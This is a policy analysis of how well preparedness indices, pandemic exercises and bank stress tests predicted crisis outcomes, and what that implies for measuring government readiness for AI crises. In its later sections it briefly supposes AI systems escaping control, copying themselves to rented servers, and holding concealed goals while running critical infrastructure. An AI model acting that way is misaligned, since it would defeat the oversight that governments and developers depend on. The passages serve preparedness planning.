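A country that tests few people and rarely records causes of death will report few COVID-19 deaths. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites research finding that countries with weak testing and surveillance commonly recorded only one in 50 or 100 COVID-19 deaths. In Zambia, postmortem testing found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. Good detection raises both a country's index score and the number of deaths it reports. As its title indicates, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* supports this explanation.

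Age also distorts the comparison. Rich countries tend to score well on the index and to have many old people, who are far more likely to die of COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated that differences in age accounted for about 47 percent (margin of error 18 to 68 percent) of the variation between countries in the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die.

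Finally, the virus did not arrive everywhere at once. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries with broadly similar age structures. The correlation between their scores and their death rates was +0.52 in July 2020. It had disappeared by the end of that year, then reached −0.55 by July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021. The five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 included Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia. A year later, all four were among the five with the highest. Goldschmidt compares such a country to a castle that looks strong because nobody has seriously attacked it.

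*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found a similar pattern among US states. It compared two preparedness scores for each state with the state's deaths in 2020. Early in the pandemic, states with higher scores reported more deaths. In the second of the three periods studied, higher scores on one of the measures were associated with fewer excess deaths.

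Goldschmidt's reversal is encouraging for the index, but income per person predicted excess deaths just as well. Across 20 European countries in July 2021, the correlation with excess deaths was −0.69 for the index, which uses 140 questions, and −0.71 for income per person.

### What remains after correction

Ledesma and colleagues tried to remove the effects of under-reporting and age for 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what a country would expect in normal times, so that nobody had to diagnose COVID-19. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle, and covered 2020 and 2021. Ledesma and colleagues then calculated how many people would have died if each age group in a country had died at the American rate:

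mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (American death rate × number of people)

Suppose the American rate were 0.1 percent for people under 65 and 1 percent for people 65 or over. At those rates, expected deaths in a country of a million people would be 800 + 2,000 = 2,800 if 20 percent of the population were 65 or over, and 950 + 500 = 1,450 if only 5 percent were. If each country had 2,000 excess deaths, the ratio of excess to expected deaths would be 0.71 in the older country and 1.38 in the younger one. The same number of deaths would be a fairly good result for the older country and a poor one for the younger.

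The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age correction, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. Higher-scoring countries thus tended to have fewer excess deaths once age was taken into account, but the scores accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition of the index, whose makers had already seen the pandemic's first year, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

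Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income per person. Each additional five points on the index was then associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, so a country 20 points ahead of another would have a ratio about 0.84 lower. That is a large effect, given that the population-weighted world average was 1.79. The p-value, roughly the chance of seeing so strong a link if none existed, was 0.0015. This is low for a single test, but they had tested 57 measures and set a stricter limit of 0.0009 to avoid lucky results, so the finding is less secure than it looks.

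The choice of death estimates matters more. Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess deaths from two other sources, the WHO and *The Economist* magazine, and the link disappeared:

| Source of the death estimates | Change in mortality ratio per five points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| *The Economist* | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| WHO | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |

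For countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Most of these countries lack reliable records, so all three groups use statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths, which are far too low there. They may be right, but IHME's models may also be biased. If the models estimate deaths partly from a country's poverty or poor health services, their estimates will be higher for countries that score badly on the index for the same reasons, and this will produce some of the correlation.

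Three of the paper's eight authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's makers, and two work for the Gates Foundation, one of its funders. They published the results that went against them, but the same analysis by people with no connection to the index would still be useful.

After the correction, better-prepared countries no longer appear to have done worse. Whether they did better is still uncertain, because the answer depends on which estimate of deaths one trusts. The American result remains a failure under any interpretation. Among 57 high-income countries, the United States had the 41st lowest mortality ratio, while Australia, Iceland and New Zealand were among the four best.

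The mortality ratio correlated most strongly with the "risk environment" category (−0.59), which covers social and political conditions such as the effectiveness of government. This was the only category whose correlation held for all three sets of death estimates. The correlation was −0.03 for "emergency response operation", which sounds closest to readiness in the sense used here.

### Trust

Bollyky and colleagues studied 177 countries up to the end of September 2021, also using IHME's estimates. They split the death rate into how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died (the infection-fatality ratio). They adjusted both figures for conditions that governments mostly cannot change quickly, such as altitude, seasons, income and age, then tested 28 factors that policy might influence. Neither the index, the Joint External Evaluation nor any of their components was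 meaningfully related to infections or the infection-fatality ratio.

This result is stronger evidence against the index than those based on reported deaths, because it uses estimates from the same institute as the favourable result of Ledesma and colleagues. The two teams made different adjustments. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for smoking, air pollution and body weight, for example, all of which a well-run health system might influence. It is unclear which analysis is fairer to the index, but a strong relation would probably have appeared in both.

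Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer infections, as did countries with more trust in government and less corruption. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5 percent of the variation in infections, and trust in government for 7.4 percent. Assuming that trust was the cause, Bollyky and colleagues calculated that infections worldwide would have been 40 percent lower if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, and 13 percent lower if every country had at least its level of trust in government. Trust had no clear relation to the share of infected people who died.

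A plausible reason is that masks, distancing and quarantine work only if millions of people comply, and people may be more willing to comply if they expect others to. Among middle- and high-income countries with wider access to vaccines, higher trust was also associated with more vaccination.

The evidence is only correlational, as Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with low trust also tend to have high inequality and corruption, and any of these could be the cause. Some of the trust surveys date from as late as 2021, so low trust may have resulted from a badly handled pandemic rather than caused it. The conditions the study adjusted for left about 61 percent of the variation in infections unexplained.

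*Analysing COVID-19 outcomes* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021), a study by members of the index's own team, offers partial support. It used *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths and counted from each country's first case to account for different arrival times. In 128 countries, less corruption and more social cohesion were associated with fewer excess deaths at 100 days, and this held in a slightly smaller group at 500 days. By then, each point on a 100-point scale of perceived honesty in government was associated with about 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Being an island, which preparedness policy cannot change, was associated with about 121 fewer.

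Other results are mixed. Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with more public confidence in government had lower mortality ratios, but they found no clear link between mortality and trust in official medical advice after adjusting for income. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that German states with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year, but larger increases in later years. One possible reason is that these states protected more of their frail residents in the first year, so more remained at risk later. With only 16 states, the pattern could also be due to chance. Trust is a better-supported predictor of infections than the index, at least early in the pandemic, but nobody has shown that a government could have reduced infections by raising trust.

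### Four explanations for the failure

Baum and colleagues mainly blame what the index left out. They list ten omissions or weaknesses, including geography, political leadership, social security, inequality, the strength of civil society and the gap between having a capacity and using it. Their best example is the United States, which scored highly for training epidemiologists, but they say political interference kept its disease-control agency from applying what those epidemiologists knew.

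Some of this fits the later data, in which corruption, trust and being an island did matter. Other parts fit badly, since Bollyky and colleagues found no significant relation between infections and income inequality, electoral democracy or whether the head of government had run a populist campaign. The populism measure is crude, and a leader's decisions in a crisis could matter a great deal without affecting this measure. But it would be difficult to do much better in advance. Scoring New Zealand's leadership in 2019 would have been much harder than calling it excellent after the country had kept the virus out.

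Baum and colleagues' examples also soon became outdated. They praised Vietnam, ranked only 50th in the index, for its low cases and deaths. Goldschmidt points out that by September 2021, after the more contagious delta variant arrived, Vietnam had more than 13,000 new cases a day. Judging an index by a few striking countries has the same timing problem as the early studies.

Mahajan (2021) argues in *Casualties of preparedness* that better indicators and more data would not have helped, because the index relied on too narrow an idea of security. In this view, its makers treated security as technical infrastructure for detecting diseases and stopping their spread, neglected the social and political conditions that determine public health, and applied one template to societies with very different histories.

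The second edition offers some support for this argument. According to the GHS Index website, the makers looked for variables associated with excess deaths and added them to the 2021 edition, but the United States still came first, with 75.9 points. On the other hand, the social and political category had the strongest relation to mortality in Ledesma and colleagues' study, which suggests that a standard template can capture some of what matters. The argument is therefore probably right about the emphasis of the index but too pessimistic about measurement. Because the new variables were chosen to match COVID-19, only another pandemic can show whether they predict anything else.

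Poor outcome data explain much of the first studies' results. Most of the correlation between higher scores and worse outcomes disappears when excess deaths are used, and correcting for age reverses it, at least with IHME's figures. But poor data cannot explain the American and British cases. Both countries keep good records of deaths, and both also did badly in the early comparisons among rich countries, most of which have adequate records.

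The index's makers gave a different defence in 2020, arguing that it lists the capacities a country has at one point in time and cannot predict whether leaders will use them. Rose and colleagues compare it to a survey of fire safety, which can record whether the alarms work but not whether people leave the building when they ring. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) adds that governments can hold each other accountable for laboratories and plans, but not for having good leaders or trusting citizens. On this view, the capacities in the index are necessary for a good response, but not sufficient.

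This is a fair account of the Joint External Evaluation, which the WHO never meant for ranking, but it is less convincing for an index that ranked 195 countries and called some of them "most prepared". The index's makers also defended ranking as a way to put pressure on governments, which works only if people think a high rank is worth having. Bollyky and colleagues cite an article published by the index on 13 March 2020 whose title refers to "identifying the most vulnerable countries" with the index and flight data, which is very close to a forecast.

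If the capacities were necessary, countries without them should have done badly. Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as countries that scored low on both measures but had low adjusted infection and fatality rates. The figures for a country like Burundi are uncertain, so these cases don't refute the claim that the capacities are necessary. But Rose and colleagues also found signs that some countries built missing capacities during the pandemic, which suggests that governments could sometimes make up for a gap in 2019.

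None of the four explanations is enough alone. Bad data and bad timing explain most of the finding that preparation made things worse. The index also leaves out political and social factors, which explains some of the rest. Its makers give a good reason to keep using such lists to find gaps, but they also concede that a high total score does not show that a country will cope.

### What carries over to AI

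Differences in reporting would be at least as much of a problem for AI as they were for COVID-19. A country that requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours will record far more of them than a country that does not. Australia, for example, had no record of the OpenAI agent's June incident until September 2026. An early comparison of national AI incident counts would therefore make the best-informed governments look worst.

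Exposure also matters. Countries with more travellers from China found the virus sooner, whatever their scores, and countries with more data centres and more AI in public services will probably have more incidents. Ledesma and colleagues could correct for age because doctors had measured how much more dangerous the virus was for old people, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. For example, it is unclear whether a hundred large data centres make a country more vulnerable than a benefits system with no paper alternative.

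Anyone who wants to test an AI readiness score should decide beforehand which harms count, how to adjust for exposure and on what date to measure the results. In Goldschmidt's 20 countries, the index failed the test in July 2020 and passed it a year later, although the scores and the virus were the same. If the people who made a score can choose the date after a crisis, they can pick one that makes the score look good.

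The pandemic also strengthens the case against a single total score. In the 2019 index, the United States scored 83.5 overall but zero for public confidence in government, which a reader who saw only the total would have missed. A government could likewise get a high total for AI readiness with excellent technical staff but no legal power to act on what they find in a crisis. It would be better to publish the separate results and make the worst one easy to see.

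The finding about trust may be the least transferable to AI, because slowing a virus required cooperation from almost everyone, while stopping a model on rented servers requires it from a few companies and officials. Trust between those companies and the government might matter in a similar way. The cryptography talks of 2026 suggest that it helps, but no study has measured it. Public trust would matter more in a crisis that reached ordinary people, for instance if a government had to ask millions of them to disconnect their devices or ignore convincing fake messages made to look like they came from officials.

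The biggest difference between testing a pandemic index and testing an AI readiness index is the number of outcomes. Researchers have nearly 200 national results from COVID-19 and still disagree about whether the Global Health Security Index's scores predicted them. An AI crisis might seriously affect only a few countries. Detecting a correlation as strong as Ledesma and colleagues' −0.39 with reasonable confidence takes about 50 countries. With five countries, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant by the usual test, which requires about 0.88.

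Countries' results with transformative AI would not be independent either. Travellers connected countries during COVID-19, but each had its own epidemic, and a government could reduce deaths at home while its neighbours failed. With AI, harm in Britain could depend more on American readiness than on British readiness. If the United States stopped a dangerous model in time, Britain would be spared whether or not it was ready, but if the United States failed, Britain might suffer badly despite excellent preparation.

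Smaller events are a more realistic test. A government could publish how quickly it expects to identify the user of a cluster or obtain a valid order, then record how long it takes in each real incident. It could do the same in rehearsals, which are easier to repeat. After 20 or 30 incidents it would know whether its estimates were accurate, without waiting for a catastrophe or comparing itself with 194 other countries. This would test only the parts of readiness that small incidents require, and a response that works for a minor break-in may still fail when five agencies and three foreign governments are involved.

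## Exercises and stress tests as a measure of readiness

Britain and the United States each rehearsed a pandemic in the few years before COVID-19, and officials in both countries found serious weaknesses. The Global Health Security Index counted only public evidence, so it missed these weaknesses, which neither government had published. Exercises therefore look like a better guide to readiness than documents, though two cases can't establish that, and much depended on what the governments did with the findings.

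### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), the scenario was an influenza pandemic in its seventh week that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived. Participants mostly worked where they would work in a real pandemic and contacted each other by phone and email. They prepared four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and ministers chaired two of them.

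The exercise showed that some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The 2011 national strategy referred to bodies that no longer existed. A careful reader could have spotted that, but other problems only appeared during the exercise. Local partnerships depended on a few specialists, for example in managing large numbers of deaths. Public Health England could send staff to all eight partnerships in the exercise, but a real pandemic would have hit all 38 in England at once.

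The evaluators judged the command structures sound but found that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They drew 22 lessons from the exercise.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists catch a new bird flu in China and carry it home. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, with 110 million Americans forecast to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

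HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS, which was supposed to lead the federal response to a simulated pandemic, had no way to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay them for help. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies. HHS and the disaster agency, FEMA, used incompatible information systems and sent separate briefings to the White House. Participants did not know how to use the Defense Production Act to get supplies, or whether the main disaster-relief law covered a pandemic.

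### What the governments had fixed by 2020

| Exercise | Weakness | Position when COVID-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | No emergency legislation ready | Officials had drafted a bill |
| Cygnus | No overview of pandemic plans, some of them out of date | The 2011 strategy was still in use |
| Cygnus | Social care might not cope with patients moved out of hospitals | No working solution; hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month |
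| Crimson Contagion | HHS could not direct other departments | No change; the White House put FEMA in charge in March 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion | No money for an immediate response | No change; Congress approved the first $8.3 billion in March 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion | Doubt over whether disaster-relief law covered a pandemic | Still open; President Trump first used the law against COVID-19 on 13 March 2020 |

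The British Coronavirus Bill is the clearest success. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* reports that Cygnus prompted the draft that the bill was based on.

The American failures are weak evidence of how well the government follows up on exercises, because it had so little time to act. The official in charge signed his summary on 9 December 2019, when the outbreak in Wuhan had probably already begun, and the first American case came in January. According to HuffPost, the New York Times reported that the administration took little action on many of the lessons. But some of the fixes needed an act of Congress, and passing one in five months would have been fast.

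Britain had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and the Covid-19 pandemic to act on the exercise's recommendations. The health department's *About Exercise Cygnus* says the government accepted all 22 and took action on every one. Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry showed that officials had completed only eight by June 2020. Both statements can be true, since starting work on a recommendation counts as action. The delay was partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic planning.

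### The wrong pandemic

Completing the other 14 would not have been enough. In its first report, published in July 2024, the inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had treated influenza as the main threat and assumed that a new strain would spread whatever they did. They therefore focused on coping with the sick and the dead, and gave little thought to preventing infections. Britain entered 2020 without a large-scale system for testing people and tracing their contacts.

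Cygnus could not have exposed this gap because its scenario started in week seven and nobody had to decide whether to try to contain the outbreak. In February 2016, officials had held Exercise Alice, a much smaller exercise on MERS, a coronavirus. Participants raised quarantine and contact tracing, but the exercise had little effect on planning, which still centred on influenza.

The government's pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). This change is sensible, but it responds to the last crisis.

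The starting point matters just as much for AI. An exercise that opens with a minister learning that a stolen model is running on certain servers skips the hard part of the crisis, which is finding the servers and the customer. Cygnus also had no live news coverage, and participants discussed mass burials and rationing hospital care without considering how the public might react.

### The bank stress tests of 2009

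A department that ignored a lesson from Cygnus faced no consequences. American banks went through a different kind of test in 2009, during the financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve and other regulators examined the 19 largest bank holding companies. Each company had to estimate its losses over two years if the recession turned out worse than economists expected, and the regulators checked and adjusted the estimates. Under that scenario, each company had to have enough capital left at the end of 2010. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. The main requirement was common equity worth at least 4 percent of risk-weighted assets.

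On 7 May 2009 the regulators published the results for each bank. Ten banks were short of capital by a total of $74.6 billion, including $33.9 billion at Bank of America. They had 30 days to submit a plan and six months to raise the money. If investors refused, the Treasury would provide it on terms that most banks wanted to avoid. Nine of the ten met the deadline, and the Treasury put more money into the tenth, GMAC.

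The bank stress test was a calculation based on the banks' loans and accounts, so it was closer to scoring documents than to watching officials perform. It worked because the regulators had set a pass mark in advance, named the banks that failed, set a deadline and arranged money for those that could not meet it. Exercise Cygnus had none of these. Its lessons went to the organisations that had taken part, which decided for themselves how urgent the lessons were.

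Consequences also give people a reason to bargain over the result. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that banks had persuaded the Federal Reserve to reduce some of the shortfalls, and that Citigroup's had fallen from an early estimate of about $35 billion to a final $5.5 billion. Some of the reduction reflected sales the bank had already agreed to. European regulators ran a gentler test in July 2010, and Ireland's two largest banks passed it four months before the country needed an international rescue. A lenient test with consequences can be worse than no test, because a pass reassures people.

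The comparison is also limited because the Federal Reserve regulated the banks and could make them raise capital, while a government that tests itself has no regulator. The nearest equivalents to one are a legislature, a national auditor or an independent body with its own legal standing. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended creating an independent body of this kind to assess preparedness and advise on it.

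### The National Capabilities Assessment

Britain now checks its preparations more systematically. In the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, officials examined 23 "response capabilities" against the worst cases that the government considers plausible. For the first time, the assessment included a red team to challenge the assessors' conclusions, as the inquiry had recommended. The Cabinet Office has published no scores from this internal assessment. It says only that the government is dealing with "systemic findings", which it does not describe.

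The national assessment probably did not cover AI as a separate subject. The Cabinet Office's public account does not list the 23 capabilities or mention AI in connection with them. It does list the subjects of a parallel assessment of local preparedness, which include cyberattacks, telecoms, floods and animal disease, but not AI. The national assessment presumably covered cyberattacks too, which would help in some AI crises.

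The gap seems to come from how Britain classifies risks. Its National Risk Register lists AI as a "chronic" risk, one that does gradual damage, while the worst cases used for emergency planning come from acute risks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all risks under review and that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the capabilities assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, and that the assessment lacks the AI scenarios it would need.

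AI can be both a chronic and an acute risk, as influenza is a yearly burden and an occasional catastrophe. A model that copies itself to rented servers over a weekend, for example, would be an acute risk, so the register could list AI twice.

### Who has rehearsed an AI crisis

The American government held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, ran it at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. It lasted four hours and had more than 50 participants, including staff from Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, participants tested a draft playbook for sharing information about such incidents. CISA counted about 150 specialists across the two exercises.

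The playbook was the main product. CISA's web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aims and the first scenario but does not report how well participants did. Both exercises dealt with cyber incidents involving AI systems, and they are now old by the standards of the field.

The most informative recent exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe designed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the officials' own government. The second round introduced an equally capable rival model that had few safeguards and was free to download, so officials could no longer solve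 the problem by pressuring one company.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. They also could not decide what to protect first, because they had no overview of how exposed their hospitals, power grids and other critical systems were. The published summary combines the results from the three countries, which probably made it easier for officials to speak freely, but voters cannot learn from it how their own country's officials did.

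Think tanks have tried more extreme scenarios. RAND runs a series, "Day After AGI", in which participants act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants playing American agencies had to interpret ambiguous signs that a company had lost control of a model. These exercises can improve participants' judgement, but they do not test a real agency's response, such as whether its duty officer answers the phone.

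China has a national plan for an AI crisis and is the only country with one, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, but there appears to be no public record of a Chinese exercise based on it. The article, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, urges Australia to add AI scenarios to its national exercises. They point out that most AI developers and data-centre operators do not know the country's emergency officials, and that it would be better for them to meet before a crisis.

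AI companies are also rehearsing for a disaster, as *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026. But leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were practising for a backlash from the public and Washington, most likely after a major cyberattack, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). Officials and companies would both learn more by rehearsing together how to stop such an attack.

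The British government has committed to holding a national-level exercise every year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2025). The 2027 exercise is on home defence, and a later one could be on AI.

### Politeness and secrecy

The people who plan an exercise often also write the report on it, as HHS did for Crimson Contagion, and they have to keep working with the agencies they criticise. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that American public health has no standard way to review exercises, and that fear of legal liability discourages frank reports. HHS was nevertheless blunt about its own lack of money and authority, perhaps because fixing these problems required others to give it more of both.

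Politeness can also make a report's wording vague. Public Health England's report repeatedly recommends that "consideration should be given to" an issue, which a department can satisfy by holding a meeting. A finding such as "HHS cannot direct other departments" is much better because anyone can check whether it is still true.

Secrecy makes it easier to neglect findings. The British government published the Cygnus report only in autumn 2020, four years after the exercise. A former senior source told PoliticsHome that officials had been reluctant to publish it because "it would terrify people". That is a poor reason for secrecy. A better one is that publishing a detailed list of the systems a country cannot defend against AI-assisted hackers would help them choose targets.

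### The share of findings closed on time

A government can publish how many of its problems it has fixed without publishing the problems:

share closed on time = findings closed by their deadline / all findings whose deadline has passed

Suppose an exercise produces 20 findings, each with a six-month deadline. After six months, officials have closed 12, dropped one as unimportant and left seven open. The share closed on time is 60 percent. Excluding the dropped finding would raise it to 63 percent, and a department could raise it further by dropping more. Dropped findings should therefore count as open unless an outside evaluator agrees to remove them. For Exercise Cygnus, the share closed was 36 percent (eight of 22) even after 44 months.

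A finding should count as closed only when officials have passed a new test of the same weakness. If an exercise showed that nobody could name a cluster's user within 12 hours, officials would close the finding by naming the user of a different cluster within 12 hours, not by writing a new procedure. This rule also forces evaluators to write testable findings.

The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in Britain's history, finished in November 2025, but the Cabinet Office aims to publish the report in winter 2026, later than the Inquiry recommended. For AI, six months is a reasonable deadline for fixing most weaknesses an exercise finds, since models improve quickly. Fixes that need legislation will take longer, and evaluators should set deadlines for them when they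 write the finding.

A department could still score 100 percent by holding an easy exercise that produces two trivial findings. The government should publish the number of findings beside the percentage, and outsiders should choose the scenario and keep it secret from participants. Even a score of 100 percent would not have given Britain a testing system in 2020, because no Cygnus finding called for one. Varying the scenarios from year to year reduces the risk of missing such a gap, but makes the results harder to compare.

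Lawmakers with security clearance could read the full list and check the published figure against it. They could also impose the consequences that Cygnus lacked, for instance by publicly questioning the responsible minister about every finding still open after its deadline. As with the banks, money for repairs should be available in advance, because a department that cannot afford to fix a weakness will argue that it was never serious.

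## Two proposals for measuring capacity for AI crises

An exercise tests a government against one scenario at a time, and Exercise Cygnus showed how much a single scenario can miss. Two teams of researchers have proposed broader measures. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a library of invented crises and judged which capabilities a government would need in each (*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, August 2026). Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues instead gathered statistics on how exposed a country is to AI risks and how well it could cope with them (*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, 2025).

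### Planning without probabilities

Governments often rank risks by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, and prepare most for those at the top. Suppose an AI disaster would kill a million people. If it has a one in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, that falls to ten deaths a year, and the disaster ranks far lower.

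According to Mengesha and colleagues, experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that the experts' median estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. A ranking of risks is therefore least reliable for catastrophes, which matter most here. The survey also did not cover whether governments could do anything about each risk.

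Planners call this situation deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, define it as one in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. They suggest starting with a plan and searching for the futures in which it fails.

A water supplier in Southern California tried this. Its 2005 plan for the next 25 years ignored climate change, so researchers at RAND tested the plan in a computer model of 200 possible futures. In nearly 120 of them, it cost at least 20 percent more than the supplier had expected. The main cause was less rain combined with less of that rain reaching the aquifers and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. Checking supply against demand every five years and adjusting the plan cut the number of expensive futures to about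 30. Adding more recycling and storage cut it to 25. The supplier won support for the new plan even from customers who doubted climate change, because nobody had to agree on the probability of a drier future.

The approach can also reveal when a conclusion depends on a particular assumption. In 2007, as Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues found that almost any other assumption about compensation reversed the conclusion.

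Both studies used computer models to calculate costs. Nobody has a comparable model of how a government would respond to an escaped AI system, so Mengesha and colleagues relied on people's judgement. Their method requires guesses about what would work in a crisis, though not about how likely one is.

Both proposals borrow the idea of planning around capabilities from the military. Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* describes it as preparing for a wide range of circumstances within a budget that forces choices. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) contrasts it with earlier planning around individual scenarios.

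Davis has another objection to using probabilities, which would hold even if experts agreed on them. A war may be unlikely because the United States is prepared for it, so cutting the capability to fight it because it is unlikely could make it more likely. This argument works for deliberate attacks, including attacks with AI. It is much weaker for accidents, since a government's ability to shut down a model does not deter the model's developer from making a mistake.

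### A library of invented crises

Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of crisis, which they consider the most severe. For each class they picked three questions with two possible answers:

| Class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
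| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | May the actor legitimately use AI for this purpose? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? | May the actor legitimately use AI for this purpose? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? |
| Cyber threats | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

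Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes. The paper gives the library's size as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations presumably did not make a plausible story.

The hypothetical crisis with the rented servers would be a loss-of-control scenario in which few actors have the capability, the harm is tangible and AI has not begun to improve itself. Going through the combinations also forces scenario writers to include cases, such as a biological accident caused by an authorized user of the model, that they might overlook if they picked only the most vivid stories.

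Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the questions still limit what the library can contain. None of the questions varies how fast a crisis develops or where the servers are, although both affect what a government can do.

The library also needs regular updating. Mengesha and colleagues cite the US National Planning Scenarios, a fixed set from the mid-2000s that kept shaping a federal list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

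### A check against five possible worlds

Mengesha and colleagues compared the library with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five possible futures that British officials can use to test policies. The original 2023 set came from a similar procedure. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate.

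The Government Office for Science's scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything and systems with concealed goals control critical infrastructure. The Office gives no likelihoods and assumes that the British government does nothing in response, so that officials can test policies against each scenario.

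Every crisis in the library could occur in at least two of the five worlds. Slow Burn was the only world that ruled out most of the library, leaving about 14 percent. Mengesha and colleagues take this as evidence that preparing for these crises makes sense even though the government is uncertain which world will occur. The test was lenient, because a crisis had to be possible in only two of the five worlds and a weakened version of it received half credit. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a first pass.

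However, Slow Burn already looks doubtful. It describes AI systems in 2030 that are poor at producing novel insights, but by December 2026 models had helped find mathematical weaknesses in widely used encryption.

### Three gates and two scales

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as a function applied to a target. The function might be immediate containment and the target compute, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. They list 65 such pairs. A rater takes one capability and one crisis and judges five things, the first three of which are yes-or-no gates:

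- Applicable: the crisis creates a need for the capability. If it does not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
- Deployable: a generally competent government could improvise the capability in time, without specific preparation.
- Necessary: the response would fail without the capability, because nothing could realistically replace it.
- Effectiveness: a scale from negligible, where the outcome is the same as doing nothing, to major, where the capability changes the course of the crisis.
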